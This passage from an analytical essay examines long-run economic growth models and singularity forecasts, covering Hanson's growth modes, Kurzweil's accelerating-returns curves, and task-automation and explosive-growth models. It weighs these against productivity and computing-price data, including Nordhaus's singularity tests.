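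For the change from hunting to farming, Hanson estimated *a* at 2.4, which makes the climb last about 2,400 years, or less than three doublings at farming speed. For the change to industry, he estimated 0.094, which makes the climb last about 430 years, from roughly 1805 to 2235, or 68 doublings at full industrial speed. The model therefore puts 2020 at the midpoint of a slow transition, when the economy's doubling time is about 12 years. It would approach 6.3 years at the end of the transition.

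Hanson gives an economic explanation for the two values of *a*. Farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, so farming replaced hunting. Industry and farming helped each other, because better farming released workers for factories and industrial techniques improved farming. But he doubts that the labels "farming" and "industry" are literally right, since a transition midpoint of 2020 means that much of today's non-farming economy still belongs to the "old" mode. The new mode might instead be the spread of knowledge through networks of specialists. In 1750 the world economy took about a century to double, while the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since then.

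The sum of four exponentials missed the data by 1.8% on average and the CES version by 1.7%. The best hyperbola missed by 10% and became infinite in 2004. The comparison slightly favours Hanson's versions, because each has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has at most three. If the errors were independent, five extra parameters would rarely improve the fit that much across 54 observations. But Hanson attributes most of his model's remaining error to swings lasting 500 to 1,500 years, so neighbouring errors are related. His versions seem to fit the series better than the hyperbola, but how much better is unclear.

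### A fourth mode

Hanson extrapolates by assuming that the next transition will resemble earlier ones in how much faster the new mode is and how much the economy grows before it arrives.

Industry's doubling time is 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks. Dividing it by the size of each past speed-up gives an estimate of the next doubling time. Growth sped up 152-fold from brains to hunting, 246-fold from hunting to farming and 144-fold from farming to industry, so a similar speed-up would bring the doubling time down to 2.1, 1.3 or 2.3 weeks, respectively.

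The date is much less certain. If industry raises output by as many doublings as farming or hunting did, the next mode should have begun in 1976 or 1996. If industry matches the brain mode's 16 doublings, the next mode would begin in 2072. Hanson also counted how many times a mode itself doubles while it dominates. Farming doubled 7.6 times and hunting 8.9 times. If industry matches either count, at 6.3 years per doubling starting from 2020, it would end in about 2067 or 2075. The brain mode's count gives 2120.

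Hanson's predicted doubling time changed between versions. In June 1998, he announced in *Long-Run Growth Trends* that he expected it to be "between one month and four years". The May 2000 abstract says "weeks, not years", and his December 2000 abstract says "days, not years". The last two differ little, since 1.3 weeks is nine days and 2.3 weeks is sixteen.

Hanson repeated the exercise in 2008 in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, where he forecast a doubling time of a week to a month. The article's figures instead give three weeks to three months, because he applies a speed-up of 60 to 250 times to the observed doubling time of 15 years. Starting from the CES model's doubling time of 6.3 years would give a range close to his, but the economy has not reached that speed. By 2023 he had settled on a doubling "every few months or faster".

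In the May 2000 paper, Hanson modeled a transition, as gradual as the last one, to a growth mode in which the economy doubles every 2.3 weeks. In the year the transition becomes noticeable, which he sets at 2041 for illustration, the growth rate rises by only 6% of its previous value. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

Hanson argued in 2008 that only an innovation that affects almost everything could move the economy to a much faster growth rate, because most sectors are too small a part of it. Wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries, so his candidate was machines that can replace human workers, most likely computer emulations of individual brains.

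### How much the regularity is worth

Two of the three speed-ups compare one economy with another, and the third compares an economy with brain tissue. Even counting all three, the pattern could easily be luck, because if each new mode were as likely to be slower as faster, three faster ones in a row would occur one time in eight.

The close agreement between the speed-ups also depends on the choice of formula. In the sum of four exponentials, successive speed-ups are about 150, 270, 15 and 4, so the next doubling time could be anything from 0.05 years (under three weeks) to four years. The CES version removes the 58-year mode and leaves three similar ratios, which narrows the range of forecasts from eighty-fold to less than two-fold. Yet its squared error is only 8.5% smaller than that of the sum. The two versions fit the data almost equally well, so nearly all the apparent precision comes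 from choosing the CES version.

Hanson tested for overfitting by fitting both versions only to data up to 1900. The sum of exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it actually grew 37-fold. The CES version, which he prefers, predicted only 22-fold growth because it placed the midpoint of the industrial transition in 2060. But its final doubling time was 6.4 years, close to the 6.3 years it gave with the full data. He concludes that the model estimates speeds better than dates. The similar doubling times suggest that the fit is stable, but nobody has observed growth at that speed.

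Both versions overestimated growth in the years after publication. The CES version implies that output would grow 2.7-fold from 2000 to 2019, and the sum of exponentials implies about 2.4-fold. By Roodman's figures, output only doubled. The hyperbola that Hanson rejected was further off, since it had become infinite by then.

### What would produce the steps

A hyperbola follows from a simple feedback between people and ideas, but a sequence of exponential modes has no comparable derivation. Roodman notes that a set of linear differential equations, one for each mode, would generate the sum of exponentials, but Hanson does not use them. These equations would also imply, oddly, that every later revolution was already under way among our ape-like ancestors. An industrial mode that doubles every 15 years and takes the lead in 1903 would have been about 10^38 times smaller in the year 1 than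 in 1903, far less than one person's output. Industry must therefore have started at some point, and the equations do not explain when or why.

Hanson himself suggests that a faster mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology, or that a larger economy may have more chances to discover one. Either would explain why growth changes speed after the economy has expanded by some large factor, but not why each new speed should be 150 or 250 times the old one.

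Hanson did derive separate speeds from economic theory in another paper, *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998). It argues that the supply of investment capital has two distinct parts. In slow growth, people's preference for consuming now over consuming later limits the rate of return. In fast growth, the world's total wealth limits investment. However, this theory has only two modes, and Hanson did not build it to reproduce the hunting, farming and industrial eras.

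Roodman observes that even with separate growth modes, output becomes infinite at a finite date if Hanson's reasoning is extended past the next transition to a cascade of revolutions. If every mode lasts eight doublings and is 144 times as fast as the one before, and the transitions take no time, the industrial mode lasts 50 years, the next mode 18 weeks and the one after that 21 hours. The whole infinite series ends less than 19 weeks after the industrial mode does.

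In such a series, the growth rate rises 144-fold, or 7.2 doublings, for every eight doublings of output. On average, the growth rate is therefore proportional to output to the power 0.9, which corresponds to p = 1.9 in dA/dt = kA^p. If continued indefinitely, Hanson's model follows a hyperbolic curve in steps.

An infinite series of modes seems unreasonable to him, and he expects growth to reach physical limits within a few decades of the next transition. Even a mode with a doubling time of two years that lasted for twenty doublings would end after forty years.

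### Whether the trend licenses a forecast

In 2023 Hanson used the extrapolation in an argument about AI risk. He expected the next transition to take roughly a decade, which would leave time to notice and correct problems. The essay *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects that he never states the rule by which he infers the future from past transitions. Its example is a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York. People would judge whether the explosion would kill everyone on Earth by working out its physical effects, not by looking at the usual length of economic transitions. They know that length is irrelevant only because they have already thought about causes. If causal reasoning has to decide when the trend applies, the trend may add little of its own.

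A comment apparently by Hanson replies that his critic offers "no other basis for estimating such rates" and appeals only to uncertainty. In 2008 he had argued more mildly that it would be foolish either to expect every pattern to continue or to ignore the few available. Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth*, sees no strong reason for growth modes to follow a regular pattern, but accepts the extrapolation as a reasonable best guess if they do.

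Hanson's reply is a fair answer to anyone who assumes that the present growth rate is permanent, because that assumption is also an extrapolation, and from a shorter record. Two past transitions are a reason to take a third seriously, but they are very weak evidence about whether the economy would then double in two weeks or in two years.

### Steps or a curve

The farming era is the best past period for comparing the two models. In Hanson's model, the growth rate stays nearly constant between the end of the transition from hunting to farming and the start of the transition to industry, while output doubles seven or eight times. On a hyperbola with Roodman's exponent, the same expansion would raise the growth rate about 18-fold. Knowing whether growth sped up between, say, 3000 BC and AD 1500 could rule out one of the models, but existing population estimates are not accurate enough to show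 this.

Evidence from the industrial era raises doubts about exponential modes themselves. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) found that total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain, rises by roughly equal amounts rather than equal percentages, and that these amounts increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. *Is Growth Additive?* (Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) reached the same conclusion about additive growth with more evidence, including the record of professional forecasts. Productivity is only one part of world output, so this result does not refute Hanson directly, but it suggests a different kind of episode, in which the percentage growth rate of productivity jumps at each break and then declines until the next.

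Another acceleration would provide the clearest evidence, because the two models predict different paths to it. With Roodman's exponent, an economy that takes 15 years to double needs seven doublings, spread over about 44 years, before it can double in one year. Those seven would include doublings that take ten, seven and five years. Hanson calculated that in a transition like the industrial one, the economy would be doubling annually within three years of the first noticeable change in growth, leaving almost no time for intermediate speeds.

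Hanson's model also implies that before total output begins to accelerate, some small part of the economy should already be growing at close to the new speed, as scientific publishing was in 1750. Such growth alone isn't enough to identify a new mode, because, as Hanson notes, fast-growing sectors almost always slow down once the size of the whole economy limits them. The sector would have to keep its pace as its share of output became large.

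## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Computing is the obvious candidate for a sector that keeps growing much faster than the rest of the economy, and the American inventor Ray Kurzweil based the best-known forecast of a singularity on its growth. He regards computing as one case of a law that covers all biological and technological evolution.

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) argues that progress speeds up through feedback, because each stage of evolution produces better methods that help create the next stage. When a process such as computation becomes more cost-effective, people also put more resources into it, which speeds it up further. Progress within any single method, or paradigm, follows an S-curve and flattens once the paradigm has exhausted its potential, but then a new paradigm takes over. Computing had already passed from electromechanical calculators to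 relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Kurzweil expected the shrinking of transistors to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to follow.

Critics compare the exponential growth Kurzweil predicts with that of rabbits in Australia, which multiplied until food and space ran out. Kurzweil replies that each stage of technology supplies the tools for the next, and that limits on matter and energy will not constrain growth for a century or two.

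### A double exponential

*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, puts the argument into equations. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers and V the computing power that a unit of money buys. Then

V = c₁W
dW/dt = c₂V

More knowledge leads to better computers, which add to knowledge faster. Combining the equations gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, which is ordinary exponential growth, with p = 1.

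Kurzweil thought his data showed something faster, so he added the resources that people devote to computation, N, and assumed that these grow exponentially too:

N = c₃e^(c₄t)
dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t) W

The percentage growth rate of knowledge is now c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t), which itself rises exponentially. The solution is a double exponential,

W = C exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄) e^(c₄t)]

where C is a constant. Growth is super-exponential, but W is finite on every date. (The 2001 essay solved the same equation wrongly and printed a formula whose exponent grows only as t².)

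Kurzweil knew that a power law with an exponent above 1 would produce an infinity. He rejected this because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of apparently finite matter and energy, and because the trends seemed to match a double exponential. He also reached a double exponential through an equation Hans Moravec tried, dW/dt = W + W ln W, which adds a logarithmic boost to growth. Kurzweil justified the boost by arguing that a network's value to each user grows with the logarithm of its size. His 2024 book, *The Singularity is Nearer*, calls the singularity a metaphor and repeats that rates of change will not become infinite.

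The argument from finite resources also counts against Kurzweil's own curve, because physical limits would stop such growth almost as surely as they would stop a hyperbola. If growth starts at 3% a year and the rate doubles every decade, the quantity multiplies by about 10^192 in a century. The observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms.

Sandberg questions why N should grow at a fixed rate independent of W, since better technology should enrich the economy that pays for computers. Any positive feedback from W to N brings back the finite-time singularity. For example, if N is proportional to W, then dW/dt is proportional to W², and p is 2. Moravec considered much the same case in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, with the power of each computer and the number of computers both growing in step with knowledge. Kurzweil's verbal statement of his law describes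 resources flowing towards whatever works, but his equations avoid an infinity only because they leave out that feedback.

### The price of computation

Kurzweil's better evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, showing how many calculations per second $1,000 bought in constant dollars. On a logarithmic scale, steady exponential growth makes a straight line, but his points curved upwards. By his account, computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2000. He fitted the formula

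S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

where S is calculations per second per $1,000. It gives 10^−5 for 1900, 10^9.4 for 2000 and 10^16 for 2023, which is about what he thought a human brain performs.

The type of computation priced in the chart changes over time. For the years after 2000, Kurzweil assumed the simple calculations that neural networks use, which he estimated cost at most a hundredth as much as conventional ones. *Moore's Law over 125 years* (2023), an investor's extension of the chart, switches from general-purpose processors to graphics chips and then to chips designed for neural networks. It plots only the record holders, leaving out thousands of weaker machines, including everything Intel had made in the previous 13 years. This is a reasonable way to track the best machines, but it overstates the improvement for a buyer who needs a general-purpose computer.

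Kurzweil's forecast for 2023 was too high. According to *Halfway to the Singularity*, his own data fell short of it by two orders of magnitude, so $1,000 bought about 10^14 calculations per second. If his formula was right for 2000, computing power per dollar doubled about 15 times in the next 23 years instead of the predicted 22.

Other series suggest that the doubling time has not been shrinking at all. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus, 2001) found growth averaging 55% a year from 1940 to 2001. AI Impacts cites a 2008 estimate by Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of a tenfold gain every 5.6 years. *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right*, The New Republic's review of the 2024 book, reports a 20-quadrillion-fold gain in 80 years. The table converts these figures into doubling times.

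| Series | Period | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's formula | 1900 | 4.1 years |
| Kurzweil's formula | 2000 | 1.2 years |
| Kurzweil's formula | 2023 | 0.9 years |
| Nordhaus | 1940–2001 | 1.6 years |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | up to 2008 | 1.7 years |
| The New Republic | 80 years to the 2024 book | 1.5 years |
| Kurzweil's later data | 2000–2023 | 1.5 years |

These averages could hide an acceleration up to 2000 and a slowdown since, but they do not support a doubling time that keeps falling. *Super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* defends the double exponential. It adds a 2023 graphics card to Kurzweil's chart, finds the trend essentially unbroken, and rejects analyses that put the doubling time at two to three years. But the chart covers about nineteen powers of ten, and on that scale a point a hundred times below the curve can look close to it.

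*The Moore's Law Update* (2024) presents the trend as 128 years old and ongoing. If the doubling time has stayed at 1.5 years since 2023, $1,000 bought about 2.5 × 10^14 calculations per second in 2025 and buys 4 × 10^14 in 2026. The formula gives 5 × 10^16 and 10^17 for those years, so the gap is now more than two hundredfold and widening.

The start of the series is doubtful too. Nordhaus found perhaps a tenfold improvement in the century before the Second World War and a sharp break around the war, which looks more like a change of growth mode than a smooth curve. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, which covers storage and transmission as well as computing, describes chance mechanisms that can produce superexponential, exponential or slower improvement. Improvement can therefore accelerate for a time without any law that requires the acceleration to continue.

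Still, Nordhaus puts the gain since 1900 at between one and five trillion times, and growth continued through every change of hardware, as Kurzweil said it would. His forecast that computation would get exponentially cheaper has held up, but the double exponential he predicted has not.

### Paradigm shifts

Kurzweil's other evidence is a plot of milestones, from the first cells through the Cambrian explosion, early humans, fire and the wheel to the World Wide Web. It shows the time from each milestone to the next against how long ago the milestone happened, both on logarithmic scales, and the points fall near a straight line that runs down to the present. Kurzweil concluded that the rate of paradigm shifts doubles every decade. Doubling alone would produce about 15,000 years of progress in the twenty-first century, measured at the pace of 2000. Kurzweil's figure is 20,000 because he expects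 the acceleration to increase.

Kurzweil's plot depends heavily on who chose the milestones. He replotted evolutionary turning points that the physicist Theodore Modis had collected from various sources. Using many lists seems to guard against one person's taste, but not against the bias towards recent events that Sandberg warned of, which all the lists may share. That bias alone is enough to produce the straight line. If a historian names one milestone for each power of ten years before the present, from ten billion down to ten, each gap is 90% of the time since the earlier event, and the plot is perfectly straight. A historian who chose milestones the same way in 1600 would have drawn the same line, ending in 1600.

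The plot also fits badly with Kurzweil's own theory. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* observes that the plotted curve is a hyperbola, and that Kurzweil apparently failed to notice this, although his book uses a hyperbola five pages later to explain mathematical singularities. On a hyperbola, the rate doubles whenever the time left before the singularity halves, so a fixed doubling time of ten years cannot describe the whole plot. If the rate on this curve had doubled between 2001 and 2011, it would have become infinite in 2021.

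Modis drew a logistic curve, or S-curve, from the same events. He assumed that the complexity a milestone adds is inversely proportional to the time until the next one, so milestones in quick succession count as bigger jumps. Sandberg reports that the best fit to the growth of complexity was an S-curve with the present at about its midpoint. The early part of such a curve looks exponential because the percentage growth rate is still 90% of its original value when the quantity reaches a tenth of its ceiling. The rate falls to half its original value at the midpoint. *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth* summarises Modis's wider argument that world population and oil production also seemed to explode before they slowed.

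Kurzweil agrees that each paradigm follows an S-curve but denies that the whole sequence does. The milestones are poor evidence for either view because people selected them partly for being recent. Modis later questioned whether the data in Kurzweil's plot were independent, and the same doubt weakens Modis's own fit.

### Output and productivity

Kurzweil drew economic conclusions that are easier to check. In 2001 he wrote that the underlying rate of economic growth would "continue to double approximately every decade". He pointed to American labour productivity, which had grown by 1.6% a year until 1994, by 2.4% a year after that, and at an annual rate of 5.3% in one quarter of 2000. He also argued that share prices should triple once investors stopped assuming that growth is linear, and that recessions would become shallow and short.

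The economist Arnold Kling (2005) quantified the idea in *Kurzweilomics*. He reasoned that if innovation drives productivity and its pace doubles every decade, productivity growth would rise from 3.5% a year in the decade to 2005 to 7% in the next decade and 14% in the decade to 2025. Output per worker would then have risen more than sevenfold between 2005 and 2025.

Productivity rose far less than Kurzweil predicted. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) puts productivity growth in the current business cycle at 2.2% a year. Even if that rate had held for all twenty years, the total rise would have been 55%. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, compared American economic growth from 2002 to 2024 with the 3.5% a year that Kurzweil had treated as a minimum. Growth exceeded that rate only in 2004 and 2021, and 2021 was a rebound from the pandemic.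 The recession that began about seven years after his essay was the deepest since the 1930s.

Productivity growth has picked up lately. Batten calculates in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* that it averaged 2.7% a year from the start of 2023 to the third quarter of 2025. The official estimate for that last quarter alone is now 5.2%. Almost exactly the same figure impressed Kurzweil in 2000, but no lasting acceleration followed. FAI fitted a standard statistical model to growth in output since late 2020 to find out what would count as a real break. A quarter with 10% annualised growth in 2026 or 2027 would fall well outside the model's 99% range, but a quarter with 5% would not.

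In his 2024 book, Kurzweil admits to being puzzled that measured productivity growth has slowed since the 1990s. His main explanation, which FAI quotes at length, is that gross domestic product misses most of the value of information technology. The computer he used as a student added its 1963 price of $3.1 million to measured output, while a smartphone hundreds of thousands of times as powerful adds only a few hundred dollars. He also values the time Americans spend on social media at over $1 trillion a year, compared with $36 billion of advertising revenue.

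This is partly right, but the unmeasured benefits are too small. The Mercatus Center reports an estimate by the economist Chad Syverson that the slowdown after 2004 had cost the United States $2.7 trillion of output. To fill that gap, the unpaid benefit to consumers from information and communications technology would have to be five times as large as measured. The American Economic Association's *Is productivity growth slowing, or just better hidden?* includes a chart based on the same work, in which no estimate of the internet's value to its users comes close to the gap. These calculations cover only what would restore the growth rate of 1995–2004. To reach Kling's sevenfold rise, unmeasured output would have to be nearly four times as large as all measured output.

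A simpler explanation is that more computing power brings diminishing benefits. Similarly, the economist Barkley Rosser wrote in a comment on Econlib (2005) that patents had multiplied for decades with little change in productivity growth, as one would expect if research has decreasing returns. Weak links may also have held growth back. On any of these explanations, computation can keep getting cheaper at the same pace while the economy grows at 2%.

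### The dated forecasts

Kurzweil wrote that his models had "proven predictive" of the 1990s, and forecast that by 2009 computers would disappear as separate objects, with glasses and contact lenses writing images directly onto the retina. The fast wireless connections he also expected did spread, but in 2026 most people still look at screens. He was more accurate in forecasting that, by the second decade of the century, computers would read documents and model what they had read, since large language models arrived towards the end of that decade.

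Kurzweil dates the singularity to 2045, when he expects people to multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the date as mostly an extrapolation of hardware, combined with a guess about the amount of computation needed to transform society. The error in the price curve therefore affects the date too. The formula gives 10^24.4 calculations per second per $1,000 in 2045. Doubling every 1.5 years from the actual 2023 level would give about 10^18.4, a million times lower, and hardware would reach Kurzweil's level only around 2075. Higher spending on computers could make up part of the difference.

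Kurzweil's other famous date is 2029. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as predicting that by then an AI will "do everything that any human being can do". That forecast is still open. In 2001 he thought the most compelling way to get there was to scan the human brain in detail, eventually with robots the size of blood cells travelling through its capillaries, and copy its methods. The language models that now make his date look less far-fetched came from training neural networks on enormous amounts of text, without any such scan.

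## Automation in economic growth models

Cheap computation raises growth only where it can replace a scarce input, and labour is the scarcest input in modern economies. A firm can invest profits in more machines, buildings or computers, but no investment can produce more adult workers within a year. Economists call an input accumulable if investment can increase it. Before fertility fell, labour was accumulable, but only slowly. AI systems that could do people's jobs would make labour accumulable again, and much faster than before, because building a computer takes less time than raising a worker.

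### Returns to scale above one

A short calculation shows why this matters. Write output as

Y = A K^d

where A is the level of technology and K stands for all the inputs that investment can increase. The exponent d gives the returns to those inputs, so doubling K multiplies output by 2^d. Technology follows the semi-endogenous equation, and a fixed share of output pays for research. In the long run, each doubling of research spending then multiplies A by 2^(λ/β), where λ reflects duplication among researchers and β the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, show that growth explodes if

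d + λ/β > 1.

They take a value of 0.32 for λ/β from the estimates by Bloom and colleagues for the American economy.

At present only capital counts towards d. Capital has earned an average of 35% of income in American private business since 1950 (Jones and Tonetti, 2026, *Past Automation and Future A.I.*), so d is 0.35 and the sum is 0.67. The model then settles into steady growth at about twice the rate of population growth. If machines could do all the work that people do, d would rise to 1 and the sum to 1.32. Doubling every input would then multiply output by 2.5, enough to more than double the inputs again, so growth would accelerate towards a finite-time singularity.

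The growing difficulty of finding ideas, a common reason for doubting an explosion, matters little here because any positive λ/β is enough for acceleration when d is 1. The acceleration fails only if some input in fixed supply, such as land, is important enough to pull d below 0.68.

This argument is the core of Davidson's 2021 report, which set the threshold for explosive growth at 30% a year. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, Davidson tentatively put the chance of explosive growth this century at 30% if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. If Davidson is right that the fall in fertility ended the long acceleration in growth, the steady growth since then is no guide to growth in an economy that can manufacture labour. Roodman's doubts about the fertility explanation also apply here.

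Erdil and Besiroglu, who wrote their review for the research institute Epoch AI, also tried the calculation without any technological progress. In this version investment can buy either ordinary capital or AI workers, and growth exceeds 30% a year if

c ≤ 150,000 × s^(10/7)

where c is the cost in dollars of an AI system that does one person's work, and s is the share of output that the economy invests. They assume that the brain performs 10^15 operations per second and that software can match its efficiency. At 2023 hardware prices, c is then about $15,000, and s has to be only 20%, an ordinary investment rate.

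The result is sensitive to estimates of the brain's computing speed and the price of hardware. If the brain performs 10^16 operations per second, c is $150,000 and the economy would have to invest its entire output. But hardware prices halve roughly every two and a half years, and ten years of that decline would bring the required investment down to 14% of output. The calculation leaves out the cost of robot bodies and any rise in chip prices from the extra demand.

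A deeper problem with counting AI systems as extra workers is that they don't add consumers. Doubling a human population doubles both output and the number of consumers, so people can buy the extra output without getting richer. With twice as many AI workers, the same number of people would have to buy more. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that raising everyone to the living standard of a country's wealthiest residents would multiply output many times without new technology. This is partly convincing, but AI cannot multiply some of what the wealthy buy, such as central land and other people's time.

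Overall, they think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI that can do nearly all tasks arrives, and they consider a probability below 20% unreasonably low. Of the nine objections they examined, they judged five unlikely to prevent explosive growth and four very unlikely. Even odds can still be reasonable because a single decisive objection would be enough to prevent it. If each of the five had a 10% chance of being decisive and they were independent, there would be a 41% chance that at least one was decisive. The objections partly share causes, which lowers the combined figure.

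One of the objections they rate lowest is that electricity, cars and computers changed daily life without speeding up growth. They answer that none of these made it possible to accumulate labour. Another is that physics sets a ceiling. It does, but they estimate that the Earth could support enough computation for 10^17 simulated workers, about ten million times the present population.

### Tasks and weak links

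So far machines have replaced people in everything at once. Real automation takes over one task at a time, and the standard model of that process comes from a 2019 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, lists two roles for AI in such models, helping to make goods and helping to make ideas. In both cases the output Y combines many tasks:

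Y = (∫ Y_i^((σ−1)/σ) di)^(σ/(σ−1))

Y_i is the amount of task i performed. Machines can do some of the tasks, only people can do the rest, and the share that machines can do rises over time. The elasticity of substitution σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is above 1, plenty of one task can compensate for a lack of others, but if it is below 1, a shortage of any one task limits total output, however much of the others is done.

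With σ at 0.5 the formula is simple, because the exponent (σ−1)/σ equals −1. Suppose every task starts at a level of 1. Splitting the tasks into two halves gives

Y = 1/(0.5/1 + 0.5/1) = 1.

If machines become infinitely productive in half of all tasks, the term for that half falls to zero and output only doubles, to Y = 1/0.5 = 2. If they become infinitely productive in 90% of tasks, output rises tenfold, to Y = 1/0.1 = 10.

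These figures assume that people in the other tasks carry on as before. In practice, workers replaced by machines would move to the remaining tasks. If half the tasks still need people, each can have twice as many workers, and output rises fourfold instead of twofold. The table shows how much output rises in each case.

| σ | Half of tasks, workers stay | 90% of tasks, workers stay | Half of tasks, workers move | 90% of tasks, workers move |
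|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3-fold | 2.7-fold | 2.7-fold | 27-fold |
| 0.5 | 2-fold | 10-fold | 4-fold | 100-fold |
| 0.75 | 8-fold | 1,000-fold | 16-fold | 10,000-fold |

Much of the disagreement about AI and growth arises because authors are considering different cells of this table. The same automation can boost growth modestly or transform the economy, depending on σ and on whether workers can change jobs.

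The model also explains how centuries of automation could coincide with steady growth. When machines make a task cheap, people spend a smaller share of their income on it, so further improvement in that task adds less to total output. Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who argued that industries with slow productivity growth would take up a growing share of the economy.

### Automation that keeps advancing

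A fixed set of weak links limits the level of output, but the set has been shrinking for centuries. Let f be the share of tasks that still need people, and assume that machines are plentiful in all the others and that workers move freely. Output is then proportional to f^(−1/(1−σ)). If f shrinks at a rate of x per year, output grows at a rate of

x/(1−σ).

If σ is 0.5 and x is 1%, growth is 2% a year, about the usual rate in rich countries. It stays at 2% for as long as x stays at 1%, even when people do only a thousandth of the original tasks. Nearly complete automation is therefore compatible with ordinary growth, provided it happens gradually.

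Growth of 30% a year requires f to fall by about an eighth each year if σ is 0.5, and by about a sixth if σ is 0.3. That pace would be extraordinary, but it need not begin early. If machines take over 1% of the original tasks every year, f falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 over a century. With σ at 0.5, growth starts at 2% a year and reaches 4% when half the tasks remain, 20% when a tenth remain and 40% when a twentieth remain. Erdil and Besiroglu use this pattern to argue that slow early growth is weak evidence against a later explosion, because the last tasks to be automated are the bottleneck.

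If f reaches zero, no weak links remain. Output becomes proportional to capital, and growth accelerates without limit because machines keep improving. If 5% of tasks are never automated, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. With σ at 0.5, output would by then have risen 400-fold, equivalent to 23 years of growth at 30% a year. A permanent weak link therefore rules out a mathematical singularity but still allows explosive growth before the slowdown. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a network of research sectors, where bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough.

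This reasoning assumes that machines are plentiful. If AI can supply only nine times as much work on each task as people do now, full automation multiplies output by only ten. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million simulated workers, far fewer than the human workforce.

### Nordhaus's tests

*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2017), a draft of the journal article Nordhaus (2021), works out which statistics should already be moving in a particular direction if an economy is heading for a singularity. Its model has two inputs, slowly growing labour and rapidly improving information capital, such as computers and software. If the elasticity of substitution between them is above 1, growth rises without limit, because information capital takes over production and also produces more of itself. If the elasticity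 is below 1, labour limits production and growth per person fades.

In his illustration, labour is constant, capital improves by 10% a year and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth looks unremarkable for decades, then accelerates sharply after about 70 years. In year 80, wages are rising by 200% a year, although workers' share of income has almost vanished.

Nordhaus first tested whether consumer spending could accelerate growth. If people spent a growing share of their money on goods with fast-falling prices, the fast-improving sectors would come to dominate and pull average growth up. He compared prices and spending in 89 categories of American consumption from 1929 to 2012 and found that the categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose share slightly, which slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Even a favourable result would have raised growth only to the rate of the fastest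 sector, so a singularity would have to come from production, a possibility that six tests address.

| Measure | What a singularity needs | Nordhaus's result | Later figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour | Above 1 | Ambiguous: close to 1 | Mostly 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Productivity growth | Rising | Negative: peaked in the 1950s, 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Recent pickup, no clear break |
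| Capital's share of income | Rising | Positive: up about 0.5 points a year since 2000 | 33% in 2000, 42% in 2023 |
| Ratio of capital to output | Rising ever faster | Negative: slow decline since 1960 | – |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rising | Positive, though the share of computers fell | Computers' share of income down to 3.0% |
| Productivity growth outside information technology | Rising | Negative up to 2014 | – |

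The last test is for mismeasurement. If computers and software were improving faster than statisticians recorded, the industries that use them would seem to produce more from the same inputs, so their measured productivity would grow faster. Nordhaus found no broad sign of this.

He extrapolated the two positive results to estimate when growth might pass 20% a year, which in his simulation happens when capital earns about 80% of income. If the trend since 2000 continued, capital's share would reach 80% around 2100. The figures that Jones and Tonetti use imply a slightly slower rise of nine percentage points in 23 years, which would move the date to near 2120.

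Later data have mostly weakened the case for Nordhaus's kind of singularity. Jones and Tonetti cite a survey of estimates that puts the elasticity between capital and labour at 0.3 on average, and two recent studies that put it between 0.4 and 0.7. They also show that computers earned about 3.7% of business income before the late-1990s boom, 4.3% at its peak and 3.0% in their latest data, although a chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Computing became so cheap that its total value shrank relative to the economy, as expected if σ is below 1. Their data were released in December 2024, so they exclude later investment in AI.

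*Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, counts four of the six predictions as rejected, though one of those four is only ambiguous in the 2017 draft. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* accepts the tests as evidence against a singularity soon, but doubts that physical capital would keep growing slowly while information capital took over.

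More seriously, an economy could fail these tests and still be heading for an explosion. Nordhaus's elasticity describes a fixed division of work between machines and people. In a task model that division changes, so growth can explode even if the measured elasticity is below 1. Capital's share of income can also mislead. In one version of Jones and Tonetti's model, growth explodes while that share stays close to 36%, because automation gives machines new tasks as fast as falling prices devalue their old ones. The tests are therefore much more informative about a singularity driven by cheap computation alone, which is roughly what Kurzweil described, than about one driven by automation.

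### Jones and Tonetti's calibration

Jones and Tonetti fit a task model to American data since 1950. Each task has one productivity for machines and another for people, and a firm automates a task when machines become cheaper than people. They set σ at 0.3.

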